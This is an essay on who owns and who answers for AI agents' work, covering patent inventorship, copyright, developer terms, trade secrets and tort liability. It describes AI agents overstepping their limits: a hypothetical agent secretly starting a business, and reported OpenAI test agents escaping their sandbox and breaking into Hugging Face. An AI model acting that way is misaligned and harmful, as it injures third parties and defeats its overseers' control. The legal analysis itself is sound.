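On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper on minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight, such as length or price, that connects every point in a network. Their method finds one without random choices, in time proportional to the size of the network. Computer scientists had looked for such a method for decades. Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quoted the statement in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

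Nobody can patent a theorem or an algorithm in the abstract, but an American patent can sometimes cover a specific technical use of one, such as a way for a telephone company to reroute calls after a cable breaks. Suppose the three had applied for a patent of that kind before posting the paper, naming themselves as inventors, and later sued a competitor.

The competitor's lawyers would start with the authors' own sentence. If the ideas behind the claimed method came from the machine, none of the three conceived it. The *Pannu* factors would not help the three, since those only determine which people on a team are inventors. The owner of a US patent that names the wrong people can usually correct it by substituting the right ones. Here there would be no one to substitute, so the patent would probably be invalid.

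Some patent rights might survive. The authors simplified the method, and if a patent claim depended on a simplification they had worked out themselves, they could say they had conceived the claimed version. They might also argue that GPT-6.2 Astra was laboratory equipment that they had used skilfully. That argument is hard to reconcile with their crediting the model with the main ideas and saying that there had been "minimal human intellectual intervention".

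In Germany the same admission would do little damage. The authors set the problem and checked the answer, and the court allows an applicant to be the inventor even if an AI system made the main contribution. Normally only someone who claims to be the real inventor can challenge who the inventor was, and the model can't bring that claim.

The three lost nothing by being candid, because nobody owns a theorem and mathematicians value an accurate account of how a proof was found. A company with an American patent to protect would have had a strong financial reason to describe the discovery differently.

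### Ideas count and supervision doesn't

Very little of the work of keeping an agent under control counts towards ownership. At the parts firm, someone might load the new bracket until it breaks, read the agent's logs, notice the server charge for the second program and cut off the bank account. None of this would make that person an inventor or an author. American patent law treats building and testing a finished idea as separate from conceiving it. The USPTO's 2024 guidance, since withdrawn, stated that owning or overseeing an AI system does not by itself make anyone an inventor, and the new guidance does not change that.

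The contribution requirement also does not encourage supervision after an invention is complete. A claim to a patent depends on what people did up to that point, and the patent then lasts for up to twenty years whether or not its owner keeps watching the agent.

Copyright leaves a little more room for oversight to count toward ownership. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *Copyright Office Solidifies Stance*, notes that the Office distinguished AI from a commissioned human artist, whom the hiring party can oversee, direct and understand. The firm objects that the Office never clearly explains why an AI user could not do the same. The objection is stronger for an agent than for an image generator, since a user can read an agent's plan, stop it halfway and redirect it. If courts accepted such intervention as authorship, firms would have a reason to steer the agent's expression, but stopping it from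 emailing customers or renting a server would still not help them own the result.

Even so, the tests sometimes lead to supervision by accident. The designer who reworked the bracket found the cracked corner because she was working closely on the part, and a patent gives the firm some reason to pay for her time. Swiss law requires a person to recognise the invention, so somebody has to look at what the agent made. But as with the control software, the effect is unreliable, because a firm that only wants something to claim could add a rib and leave the corner alone.

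### Overstating the human share

At least at first, claimants run little risk in exaggerating a person's contribution. The USPTO presumes that the named inventors are correct, and the German patent office generally doesn't check. The US Copyright Office handles about half a million applications a year, and it learned about Allen's use of Midjourney only because his picture had made the national news, which few works do.

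An American inventor signs an oath and can go to prison for deliberately lying in it. Courts can also refuse to enforce a patent obtained by deceit, and the Copyright Office's brief cites a case in which a claimant lost a registration for knowingly including someone else's material. But it is hard to prove that someone lied about conception while the meaning of that word is in doubt. The owner of the parts firm, for example, could study the agent's drawing, decide that the idea was now hers, and sign the oath sincerely.

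Some official rules also omit AI systems from the record. If a foreign application names both a person and an AI system as inventors, the USPTO requires the matching American application to list only the person, because inventors must be human under its rules. A reader of the American patent therefore can't tell from the inventor list that anyone had credited an AI system.

The German ruling is better on this point because it removes most of the reason to lie. Thaler could state on the form that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention, and the judges called the remark legally irrelevant. An applicant can therefore tell the truth about the machine without losing the patent, so long as he doesn't call it the inventor, though the two wordings differ only slightly. The Copyright Office also lets an honest applicant keep some protection, as Allen could have done, but not for the part the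 machine made.

Overstating a person's contribution matters for safety when something breaks. If the register shows that an experienced designer conceived a bracket, a customer or insurer may assume she understood the loads on it. If she only approved the agent's drawing, that assumption is false, and an investigator will question someone who can't explain the fault.

Firms that hope to sell their patents may have a reason to keep good evidence of what a person contributed. Atamewan (2026), in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, argues that doubt about who invented something is a separate risk, which should lower the price of an AI-assisted invention. Züst and colleagues already advise clients to document how a person identified the problem, thought of solutions and directed the AI. Such a file is useful, but the firm compiles it to support a claim, so it will probably emphasize the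 person's strongest contributions. The Chinese courts' insistence on original records is a better check, because a claimant can't easily improve them afterwards.

### A named person

Defenders of these rules could reply that they at least keep a person informed and on record. An American inventor must be able to describe the invention in detail, so at least one person should understand what the agent made. The inventor's name appears on a public document, and a court can question her. The Copyright Office defends its disclaimers on similar grounds, arguing that they give the public and the courts a reliable record of which parts of a work a person made.

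If the firm didn't apply for a patent, the agent's drawing of the bracket might go straight to the cutting machines without anyone there studying it. Applying would force someone to learn what was new about the bracket, and that person would be the obvious one to ask if it snapped.

But she would be on record as the source of an idea, with no duty to follow what happened to it. She could leave the firm the next day, and the firm could sell the patent to a company that had never seen the agent. The record also covers only what somebody chooses to claim, and nobody at the parts firm has applied to register the second program because nobody there knows it exists.

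## What contracts and trade secrets decide between developer and user

The owner of the parts firm had to accept the developer's terms of service before she could type "raise profits". In practice, that contract decides whether she or the developer owns the rented agent's work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let the user own the output and hold the user responsible for what an agent does.

### Rights, "if any"

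Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), an individual user owns the output as far as OpenAI is concerned, and OpenAI assigns her all its own rights in it, "if any". The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement for businesses uses the same formula. Anthropic also assigns its rights "if any", to individuals in its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and to companies in its *Commercial Terms of Service*, but in both cases only if the customer complies with the terms. Google assigns no rights, and Google Cloud's terms for business customers state only that Google does not assert ownership of new intellectual property in the output. In its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), for programmers who build on its models, Google promised that it "won't claim ownership".

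An assignment of rights "if any" resembles a quitclaim deed, in which someone gives up any interest they may have in a piece of land without promising that they have one. It helps the parts firm if a court would otherwise find that the developer owned rights in the output. If a British judge decided that the developer had made the arrangements for the control software, OpenAI's or Anthropic's assignment should pass the copyright to the firm. Google's wording might not. Google would then hold a copyright it had promised not to assert, and the firm would have no copyright to enforce against a copier.

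In the United States, nobody owns a copyright in software the agent wrote alone, so the assignment has none to transfer. Terms.Law, a commentary site, warns users of Google's consumer products not to assume they have exclusive rights in what they generate. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it. The firm can make the workshops that buy its software promise not to copy it, but it can't hold a stranger who comes across a copy to that promise.

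Some contracts limit what the user owns or may do with the output. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) do not assign the user the audio from its voice feature and allow only non-commercial use of it. Material that a connected app supplies belongs to neither OpenAI nor the user. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* forbid customers to show third parties the output of many of the unreleased products they test.

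OpenAI and Google also warn that other customers may receive similar output. If two rival firms ask the same agent for a lighter bracket and get the same drawing, the developer has no claim to either copy, but neither firm can stop the other from using the design.

### Terms for agents

An earlier version of Anthropic's consumer terms made users responsible for the prompts they submitted. The current version also makes them responsible for all "Actions", such as operating software or interacting with other systems. Users are not supposed to rely on an action without independently confirming that it was accurate. Business customers are responsible for all activity under their account.

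OpenAI's terms now include a section on "dots", its name for agents that act for a user, and similar features. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to terms of service, dates the change to September 30, 2026. Under these terms, users decide what access and authority to give an agent and are responsible for what it does on their behalf. They must provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting clear instructions and limits and reviewing what the agent does and sends. They must also monitor the accounts it pays from. The owner of the parts firm has probably broken these rules already, since "raise profits" sets no limits and nobody reviewed the server rental.

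Google Cloud makes the customer "solely responsible" for an agent's actions. The customer must decide whether the agent suits the job and what it may connect to, and must supervise it in live use. Google also says an agent's actions are not "Generated Output", the term it uses when it gives up ownership and when it offers protection against infringement claims. The second program's code would presumably be output, but renting the server, signing up workshops and taking commissions would be actions. Google does not appear to want the commissions, but the firm would bear full responsibility for that business without any matching promise about what the business earns.

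Loyal Agents, a project proposing duties for AI services that act for consumers, surveyed the terms of four consumer products. None of the providers had voluntarily accepted a duty of loyalty or care to the user, and paying for a better plan made little difference.

It makes sense to ask the user to check some things. The parts firm knows its machines, chose to connect the bank account and can load a bracket until it breaks, while the developer never sees the workshop. If developers had to answer for everything an agent did after a two-word instruction, they would probably let agents do much less. But a firm of twelve cannot test the model, and after seeing one agent behave well for a month, it has no good way to judge whether that agent will start a business the next week. The developer trained the model and can learn from failures across many customers.

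The developer also keeps the power to stop the agent. Anthropic can suspend a business customer if it reasonably believes the customer is breaking its usage rules, and Google can suspend some uses on suspicion alone. Both can cut off access faster than they could persuade a customer to supervise better. Yet the developer has limited financial reason to look for problems, because the contract caps what it owes the customer. For most claims, Anthropic owes a business no more than the last twelve months' fees. An individual can recover up to six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater. These caps do not bind injured third parties, whose claims depend on liability law.

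### When the developer pays

All three developers offer business customers an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the cost of a claim, in case a third party claims that the output infringes its intellectual property. These indemnities don't cover product failures, such as a bracket that snaps.

| Terms | Rights in the output | Developer covers infringement claims | Barred uses of the service or output |
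|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals | User, with OpenAI's rights "if any" | No | Training competing models; presenting output as human work |
| OpenAI, businesses | Customer, with OpenAI's rights "if any" | On some plans | Training competing models |
| Anthropic, individuals | User gets Anthropic's rights "if any" | No; the user indemnifies Anthropic | Competing products and models |
| Anthropic, businesses | Customer, with Anthropic's rights "if any" | Yes, for paid use | Competing products and models |
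| Google Cloud, businesses | Google asserts no ownership | On listed paid services | Competing products; replacing Google's models |

The parts firm might not get as much protection as the table suggests. OpenAI's promise on output covers customers who use its API and those on the Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare plans. The clause does not mention the Business plan, which a firm of twelve might well choose.

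The exclusions matter more. If the control software turns out to contain someone else's code, OpenAI's promise does not cover a customer who has modified the output or used it with other companies' products, and control software has to be used with a cutting machine. Anthropic's exclusion for such combinations is narrower and applies only to the extent that the claim arises from them. But if the bracket infringes a patent, Anthropic will not pay for a claim that arises from practising "a patented invention contained in an Output", which the firm does each time it cuts a bracket.

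These exclusions also force the firm to choose between a stronger claim to own the agent's work and protection if the work belongs to somebody else. The firm's claim is stronger if its employees have reworked it, but Google covers only unmodified output, and OpenAI withdraws its cover once the customer has changed the output.

Google requires customers of Co-Scientist, a system of several agents that proposes scientific experiments, to review and verify its proposals and make a "meaningful modification" before using them. A researcher who follows this rule is more likely to count as an inventor, though Google does not indemnify users of preview products in any case. The rule is unusual because it makes checking a condition of use, whereas other contracts mostly tell users that checking is their responsibility.

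The indemnities do give customers a reason to watch for copied material, but not to test whether a cutting speed is safe. All three developers refuse to pay if the customer knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to infringe. OpenAI and Google also refuse if the customer ignored or switched off the filters and source citations they provide.

The firm could violate these restrictions without knowing it. An agent told to raise profits might notice that the developer's fees are a large expense and train a cheaper model on its own past output. All three companies forbid this, at least when the new model competes with theirs, and the firm would be responsible even if nobody there had thought of the idea.

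OpenAI also forbids individual users to present output as human work when it isn't. An applicant who registered ChatGPT's text as her own would therefore break a contract as well as mislead the Copyright Office. But only OpenAI could enforce the contract, and it would seldom learn of the breach.

### Information with no author

Trade secret law can protect the firm's settings even if an agent worked them out alone, which an assignment cannot do. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because other people do not know it and could not readily find it out by proper means. The European Union adopted a similar test the same year. Neither law requires a human author or inventor. Protection requires no application and lasts until the information gets out, with no fixed term.

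The law still has to identify who holds the secret. Under the European directive, the holder is whoever lawfully controls it, while the American statute looks to rightful title or a licence. The cutting settings are on the developer's servers as well as the firm's, but the developer's promises about ownership and confidentiality show that the firm is the rightful holder. Those promises also help to keep the settings secret, although a contract can't create a copyright in the software.

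Trade secret law also lets a firm sue some people who aren't bound by its contracts. If a customer breaks a promise by passing the settings to a rival who knows, or should know, about the breach, the firm can sue the rival too. It has no claim against someone who works out the settings independently or learns them by taking apart a product they bought fairly.

That limit is a particular problem for agents' work. A rival could lawfully give the same agent the same instruction and get the same settings. If the agent would give them to anyone who asked, a judge might also find them too easy to discover to count as a secret. The parts firm has a better case if the settings depend on its own files, such as years of blade wear records, because a rival's agent would not have those.

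Reasonable measures to protect a trade secret begin with the choice of account. Anthropic treats a business customer's inputs and outputs as confidential and may not train models on them. It may train on individuals' conversations unless they opt out, and even then it may use conversations flagged for safety review. OpenAI makes a similar distinction between business and individual users. In its 2024 terms for programmers using Gemini, Google warned that people might read what users submitted to the free service and told users not to submit confidential information.

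Anthropic's consumer terms cover Claude Code, a programming agent, on an individual plan, and its commercial terms cover it on a business plan. An employee who uses a personal subscription to work on the cutting settings could weaken the firm's claim that it took care to keep them secret.

### The bracket and the settings

The bracket can't stay secret for long, because anyone who buys one can measure it. The firm must patent it soon or accept that others may copy it. In the United States, an applicant generally has one year to file after first putting a product on sale. In Europe, a sale that reveals the design usually rules out a later patent.

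The cutting settings are different because a finished bracket doesn't reveal them. A patent could stop even a rival who found the same settings independently, but the application would have to describe them. Patent offices normally publish applications after eighteen months, whether or not they grant them. An American applicant who files nowhere else can ask for secrecy until the grant. Even after the grant, a court might find that no human conceived the invention, and by then every competitor could have read the settings.

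Suppose a valid patent on the settings would be worth $100,000 to the firm and keeping them secret would be worth $40,000. If the firm publishes the settings and then loses the patent, it has neither the patent nor the secret. Leaving aside legal costs, the firm should apply for the patent only if it has more than a 40% chance of surviving. Since an agent chose the settings after a two-word instruction, its chance in the United States is probably much lower than that.

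If a firm keeps its settings secret, a rival may patent them. American law gives a defence to a business that had been using a process commercially for at least a year before the rival applied, so the firm should keep dated records, and the agent's logs would serve well. Those logs would weaken a claim that an employee invented the settings, but a firm relying on secrecy has no reason to hide the agent's part.

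The safest plan is to patent the reworked bracket and keep the settings secret. Selling the control software makes secrecy harder because the software contains the settings. The firm could run the software on its own server, or sell copies only to workshops that agree to keep it confidential.

### Guarding the agent's work and hiding it

Trade secret protection, unlike a patent, can end the first time somebody publishes the secret. An agent could destroy a secret by posting its code on a public forum to ask for help. The firm therefore has a continuing reason to limit which files the agent can open and where it can send them, and to know how many copies exist.

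The second program could also leak the settings by sending them to the workshops it finds work for, and the firm can't take precautions against a program it doesn't know about. Fagan's Orphan AI, by contrast, keeps its diagnostic algorithm secret from Parent. Accession might make Parent the owner of the algorithm, but Parent could hardly be the lawful controller of information it has never seen.

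Some precautions against leaks also reduce other risks. An agent that needs permission to email strangers or open accounts is less likely to give away the settings or start an unauthorised business. But a well-guarded secret can still be dangerous. If one setting can shatter a blade, locking the server won't prevent that, and the firm now has a financial reason to keep out the people most likely to notice the danger.

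Trade secret law lets the firm show the settings to an engineer or insurer who agrees to keep them confidential. An American employee can report a suspected violation in confidence to a government official without liability for disclosing the secret. The developer may also be able to see the settings. Under its *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic may keep and review customers' inputs and outputs for safety on models it designates as "Covered Models", even if it had otherwise agreed not to retain them. Such a review might catch an agent that was breaking into other companies' computers, but a reviewer who knows nothing about steel would probably miss a bad cutting speed.

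The workshops that buy the software have the strongest reason to examine the settings. Before signing, they could bargain for a right to inspect them, but a small workshop may not think to ask, and the firm may refuse. Without that right, a workshop would probably have to wait until a blade shattered and it had grounds to sue before it could ask a court to order the firm to hand over the settings and the agent's logs.

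## Who answers for the harm an agent does

Suppose a blade shatters at one of the workshops that bought the control software and injures the woman operating the machine. She never agreed to the developer's terms or the parts firm's, so those contracts don't limit what she can claim. Finding out who owns the software won't help her. Tort law, which covers wrongs even between people with no contract, offers her several rules that lead to different defendants.

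### Carelessness

She would probably start with negligence. She would have to show that the firm owed her a duty to be careful, did less than a reasonable business would have done, and so caused an injury it should have foreseen. In California the duty comes from section 1714 of the Civil Code. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*, an analysis of a 2025 bill, summarises the section as making people responsible for injuries that follow from a lack of ordinary care "in the management of their property or person". An agent is arguably property, so its owner may owe a duty of care in managing it.

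The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to look at how carefully a company chose its AI supplier, tested the agent, monitored its output, kept people involved and responded to incidents. The parts firm would do badly on most of these counts. Its owner typed two words, connected the agent to the machines and the bank account, and sold the cutting settings to strangers without checking them. Anyone who sells settings for other people's machines can foresee that a bad setting might break a blade, so the operator has a good case.

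A claim over the second program would be harder. Suppose it sends a workshop the wrong load for a job and the press crushes an operator's hand. The operator would have to show that a reasonable bracket maker could have foreseen that an agent told to raise profits might start a business by itself. That would have been difficult a few years ago, but news coverage of agents now gives firms less excuse for failing to foresee it. Frankfurt Kurnit also expects the standard of care to rise as good practice becomes established.

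If a court still found that the firm had no reason to expect the program, the firm would owe nothing, but it could own the program and every commission under accession.

Liability for negligence gives a careful firm a reason to keep records. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, advise defendants to show how they limited the agent's authority, what controls they had in place and how the system was configured at the time. The same logs that would weaken a firm's claim to have invented the bracket could show that it supervised its agent properly, though a firm that did not supervise its agent would rather have no logs.

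### The defence that California abolished

A defendant might also argue that the agent acted alone, so no person or company caused the injury. According to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature, tort law focuses on human action, and developers and users might try to avoid paying damages by arguing that the system acted independently, for example when it misdiagnoses a patient.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), known as AB 316, took effect on January 1, 2026. Under it, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, and the state's federation of labour unions supported it.

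The statute removes one argument and leaves the rest of tort law unchanged. It does not create strict liability, as Lee and colleagues point out, and defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The parts firm therefore couldn't argue that the second program acted by itself, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the program did. Much of the evidence for the two arguments would be the same, so courts will have to decide how much of the barred argument a firm can still make as an argument about foreseeability.

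Blaming the program was not a promising defence even without a statute. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline blamed its chatbot, as if it were a separate company, for misinforming a customer about bereavement fares. According to Lee and colleagues, the Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline liable.

AB 316 doesn't mention owners. A company that bought the second program as an investment, and never developed, modified or used it, would fall outside the statute. The statute covers both the developer and the user, and a court can divide the blame between them. Under accession, by contrast, a court looks for a single owner even when several people contributed.

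### Why an agent is not quite an employee

An employer has to pay for the wrongs its employees commit within the scope of their work, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. Copyright law uses the same scope-of-work test for work made for hire, so an employer that owns a programmer's code also answers for the damage she does at work. It would be attractive to have one party both own an AI agent's output and answer for its harm, and the law firm Baker McKenzie thinks general principles of agency law point towards making the people behind an agent responsible for it.

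The rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs applies to an AI only by analogy. An AI system has no legal duties, so it can't commit a wrong for an employer to be liable for. Agency law also requires the agent to consent to act for the principal. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of this area of law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

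Even if a court overlooked all this, the parts firm might escape liability. Under the factors in *Reid*, its agent looks more like an independent contractor than an employee, and people who hire independent contractors usually aren't liable for the contractors' negligence.

Another part of agency law, ratification, may be more useful. Under it, a principal who knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act may become responsible for that act. If the firm's owner notices the server charge, discovers how the program earned the commissions and keeps the money, she may also have to answer for how the program behaved. This connects gain to liability directly, but it gives her some reason not to look into the charge. That reason is limited, because someone who knows she lacks the facts and takes the money anyway generally can't plead ignorance.

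Contracts work in a similar way. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract made by an electronic agent can be valid, provided the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". If the second program promised a workshop ten hours of work and charged a commission, the firm would have to rely on that contract to collect the commission, so it could hardly deny owing the workshop the ten hours.

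Agency law can also make the supplier of an AI system liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed job applicants to pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which supplies AI tools for screening applications. The theory was that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its tools.

### Wrongs that require an intention

Some claims, such as fraud, depend on what the wrongdoer knew or meant. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), by Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, compares AI programs to agents that act for human principals and create risks for other people, but do not have intentions as humans do. If the law required intent, a company could avoid liability by giving the work to a program.

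Ayres and Balkin would judge AI agents by objective standards. A court could presume that an actor intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, or it could apply a rule that doesn't require intention, such as reasonable care or strict liability. In either case, the people and companies that design, deploy and use the agent would be responsible.

Ayres and Balkin use defamation as one example. An American public figure who sues over a false statement must prove that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The rule exists so that fear of a lawsuit doesn't stop people from discussing public affairs. A program can't be afraid to speak, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to protect it, and they compare it to a defective product that passed through many hands before reaching the consumer. For copyright, they propose asking whether an AI company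 took enough reasonable steps to reduce infringement, instead of arguing over every output separately.

The argument is persuasive for the parts firm. If its agent falsely told customers that a rival's brackets had failed a safety test, the rival would lose just as much whether or not anybody meant to lie. The argument is weaker for public debate, because a developer worried about lawsuits could train its model to avoid discussing controversial people, which would be a loss to readers though not to the program.

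In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay argue that existing doctrines already attribute an agent's conduct to a human principal. They keep the idea of intention but define it by function. Courts infer a person's intentions from conduct, and they attribute intentions to corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay therefore separate status (whether something is a legal person) from attribution (how the law assigns intent and responsibility). An agent's conduct could count as intentional in a fraud claim without the agent acquiring any rights, and the claim would be against a human or a company. They treat liability rules, regulation and insurance as a further matter, which they call governance.

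As Lee and colleagues summarise the proposal, a court would consider five factors: how far the system went beyond its instructions, whether it kept pursuing its goal despite obstacles, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and where it was deployed. These factors are not yet a recognised legal test.

The second program would score highly on the first factor, since it turned two words into a business. In a negligence case, the same gap between the instruction and the act would help the firm, because it makes the act harder to foresee. Even if the factors showed that the program behaved like someone committing fraud, a court would still have to decide whether the firm or the developer should answer for it.

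### Defective products

A manufacturer generally has to pay for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful. That rule applies to the parts firm if its new bracket snaps, and to a rival that copies the design for the copies it makes.

American courts have not settled whether software is a product under product liability law. Frankfurt Kurnit notes that this law developed around physical goods, but that a claimant could call an agent defective because it lacked guardrails or did not require human approval for high-stakes actions. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a wrongful-death case about a 14-year-old who had used a chatbot, a federal court in Florida let several claims proceed, based partly on allegations about the product's design, without deciding whether the allegations were true. Lawyers often plead strict liability and negligence together, as the Tech Justice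 Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) does for both defective design and failure to warn.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective software, including AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume the product defective if the manufacturer refuses. She could therefore obtain the agent's settings and logs, and a manufacturer without such records would find it harder to defend itself.

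The directive ties liability to control more closely than the other rules do. A manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that did not exist when it released the product. But it remains liable if the defect comes from a software update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the product is still within its control. Control includes being able to supply updates. If the parts firm ran the cutting software on its own server, it could correct a dangerous setting and would be liable for failing to.

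Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and it doesn't cover damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. If the blade injured the operator and wrecked a $30,000 machine, she could claim for her injury, but the workshop would have to rely on its contract or on national negligence law for the machine. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If the firm built a commercial product with such a model, the firm would be liable as manufacturer, but the model's publishers would not.

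The manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person. A developer's terms could still let the developer recover money from the user afterwards.

### A duty to monitor before anyone is hurt

The EU's AI Act requires some users, whom it calls deployers, to supervise AI systems whether or not an accident happens. Deployers are people or organisations that use an AI system under their own authority for non-personal purposes. The main duties in Article 26 apply to high-risk systems. Deployers of these systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor how the system operates. They must keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk, they must suspend its use and tell the provider.

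These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. EU lawmakers have postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

The duty falls on whoever uses the system, so the parts firm would have it even though the developer owns the system. But most of what the firm's agent does would probably not count as high-risk. The firm would need to appoint a competent person to watch the agent if the agent ranked job applicants, but not if it quietly started a business. Breaking the rules can lead to a fine, but the Act does not itself give an injured person compensation.

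### Cows, dogs and bears

Under accession, the owner of a cow also owns her calf, and a matching rule of liability makes the same person pay for the damage the calf does. In most American states, someone whose cattle wander onto a neighbour's land and trample the crops has to pay, however good the fence was. Applied to agents, the rule would make the parts firm pay for all the harm the second program did, including harm the firm could not have foreseen.

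American law treats owners of some animals more strictly than others. Someone who keeps a bear is liable for the kinds of harm that make bears dangerous, even if she has taken every precaution. At common law, a dog's owner is usually strictly liable only if she knew, or had reason to know, that this particular dog was dangerous, though many states have passed stricter dog-bite laws.

The dog rule would treat the developer and the user of an agent differently, because a developer that had seen its agents misbehave in testing would know of the tendency, while a firm of twelve that had watched one agent behave well for a month would not. The rule covers anyone who possesses the animal as well as its owner, and both companies in a sense possess a rented agent, since the developer runs it and the firm directs it.

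Roman law shows what can go wrong if liability depends only on ownership. According to the *Institutes* of Justinian, the owner of a domestic animal that did damage could hand over the animal instead of paying. If a bear escaped and hurt someone, its former owner wasn't liable at all because he had stopped owning it when it got away, so the rule rewarded him for losing control. Modern American courts generally hold the keeper liable for what the bear does after it escapes, and a rule for agents should likewise hold the keeper liable for what an agent does after it escapes.

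No court appears to have applied these rules to software. A drawback of doing so is that a small firm would be liable for faults in a model it could not inspect.

### The Hugging Face case

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in San Francisco Superior Court. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is against the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to a hundred unnamed defendants.

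The state relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers a whole community. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about how safely it tested them. He also alleges that it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face reported it. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, adds that, according to the state, OpenAI officials acknowledged losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) also reports an accusation that the company obstructed the state's investigation.

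OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Bonta's lawyers call the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismiss talk of rogue AI as science fiction. Under AB 316, OpenAI can't use the agents' autonomy as a defence, but it can still dispute foreseeability, so the state concentrates on what the company knew about its models before testing them.

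The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, two defendants would owe $400,000 in total, which is very little for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of misleading statements. The orders to change practices and surrender profits would probably still matter more. Unlike ordinary damages, the amount surrendered would be based on OpenAI's gain rather than the victim's loss.

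A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), had already sued OpenAI over the break-in on September 29. LASST relies on AB 316, but that statute only removes a defence, so the claim itself rests on the Unfair Competition Law and California's computer crime law. The computer crime law covers people who knowingly access a system without permission, so LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

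Ayres and Balkin, and Gervais and Nay, are concerned with this kind of claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST's complaint cites evidence that some agents reasoned that their conduct was out of scope and unethical. Under Gervais and Nay's approach, a court might find that the agents acted knowingly and attribute their conduct to OpenAI. Ordinary doctrine requires LASST to find a human who knew or chose not to know.

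LASST isn't asking for damages. It had to show an injury of its own, so it cites the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing others on the incident. Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not sued by early October. A careless developer pays nothing under a liability rule if the victim doesn't sue, unless the law lets a state or a nonprofit act instead.

OpenAI trained the models, ran the agents and set their tasks, so no other firm had a better claim to the results or a larger share of the blame. If the allegations are true, the company did not notice what its agents were doing, even though it held all those roles.

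### When one party gains and another pays

The parts firm shares its agent with a developer and sells to strangers, so gains and losses can separate more easily.

| What goes wrong | Who gains from the activity | Who probably pays |
|---|---|---|
| A bracket the firm made snaps and injures someone | The firm | The firm, as manufacturer |
| A rival's copy of the bracket snaps | The rival | The rival |
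| A cutting setting shatters a blade and injures an operator | The firm through its fees, the developer through its rent | The firm, and perhaps the developer |
| The second program causes an injury nobody could foresee | The firm through its commissions | Nobody, so the victim bears the loss |

Because nobody owns the bracket's design, the rival can sell copies without paying the firm, but it is liable for them even if it never tested the design. The firm has the agent's logs and may know about the cracked corner, but it loses nothing when the copies fail.

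The victim loses most in the last case. Suppose the second program has earned $20,000 in commissions when the press injures the operator, who loses $50,000 after any insurance. Under negligence, a firm that could not have foreseen the program keeps the $20,000, and the operator bears the $50,000 loss. Under the rule for wandering cattle, the firm pays her and ends up $30,000 worse off. Fagan's proposal to hold the Parent strictly liable for Orphan AI would have the same effect. That is fairer if the firm also claims the commissions by accession, because a firm that claims the earnings of a program it didn't know about can't reasonably object to paying for accidents the program caused without its knowledge.

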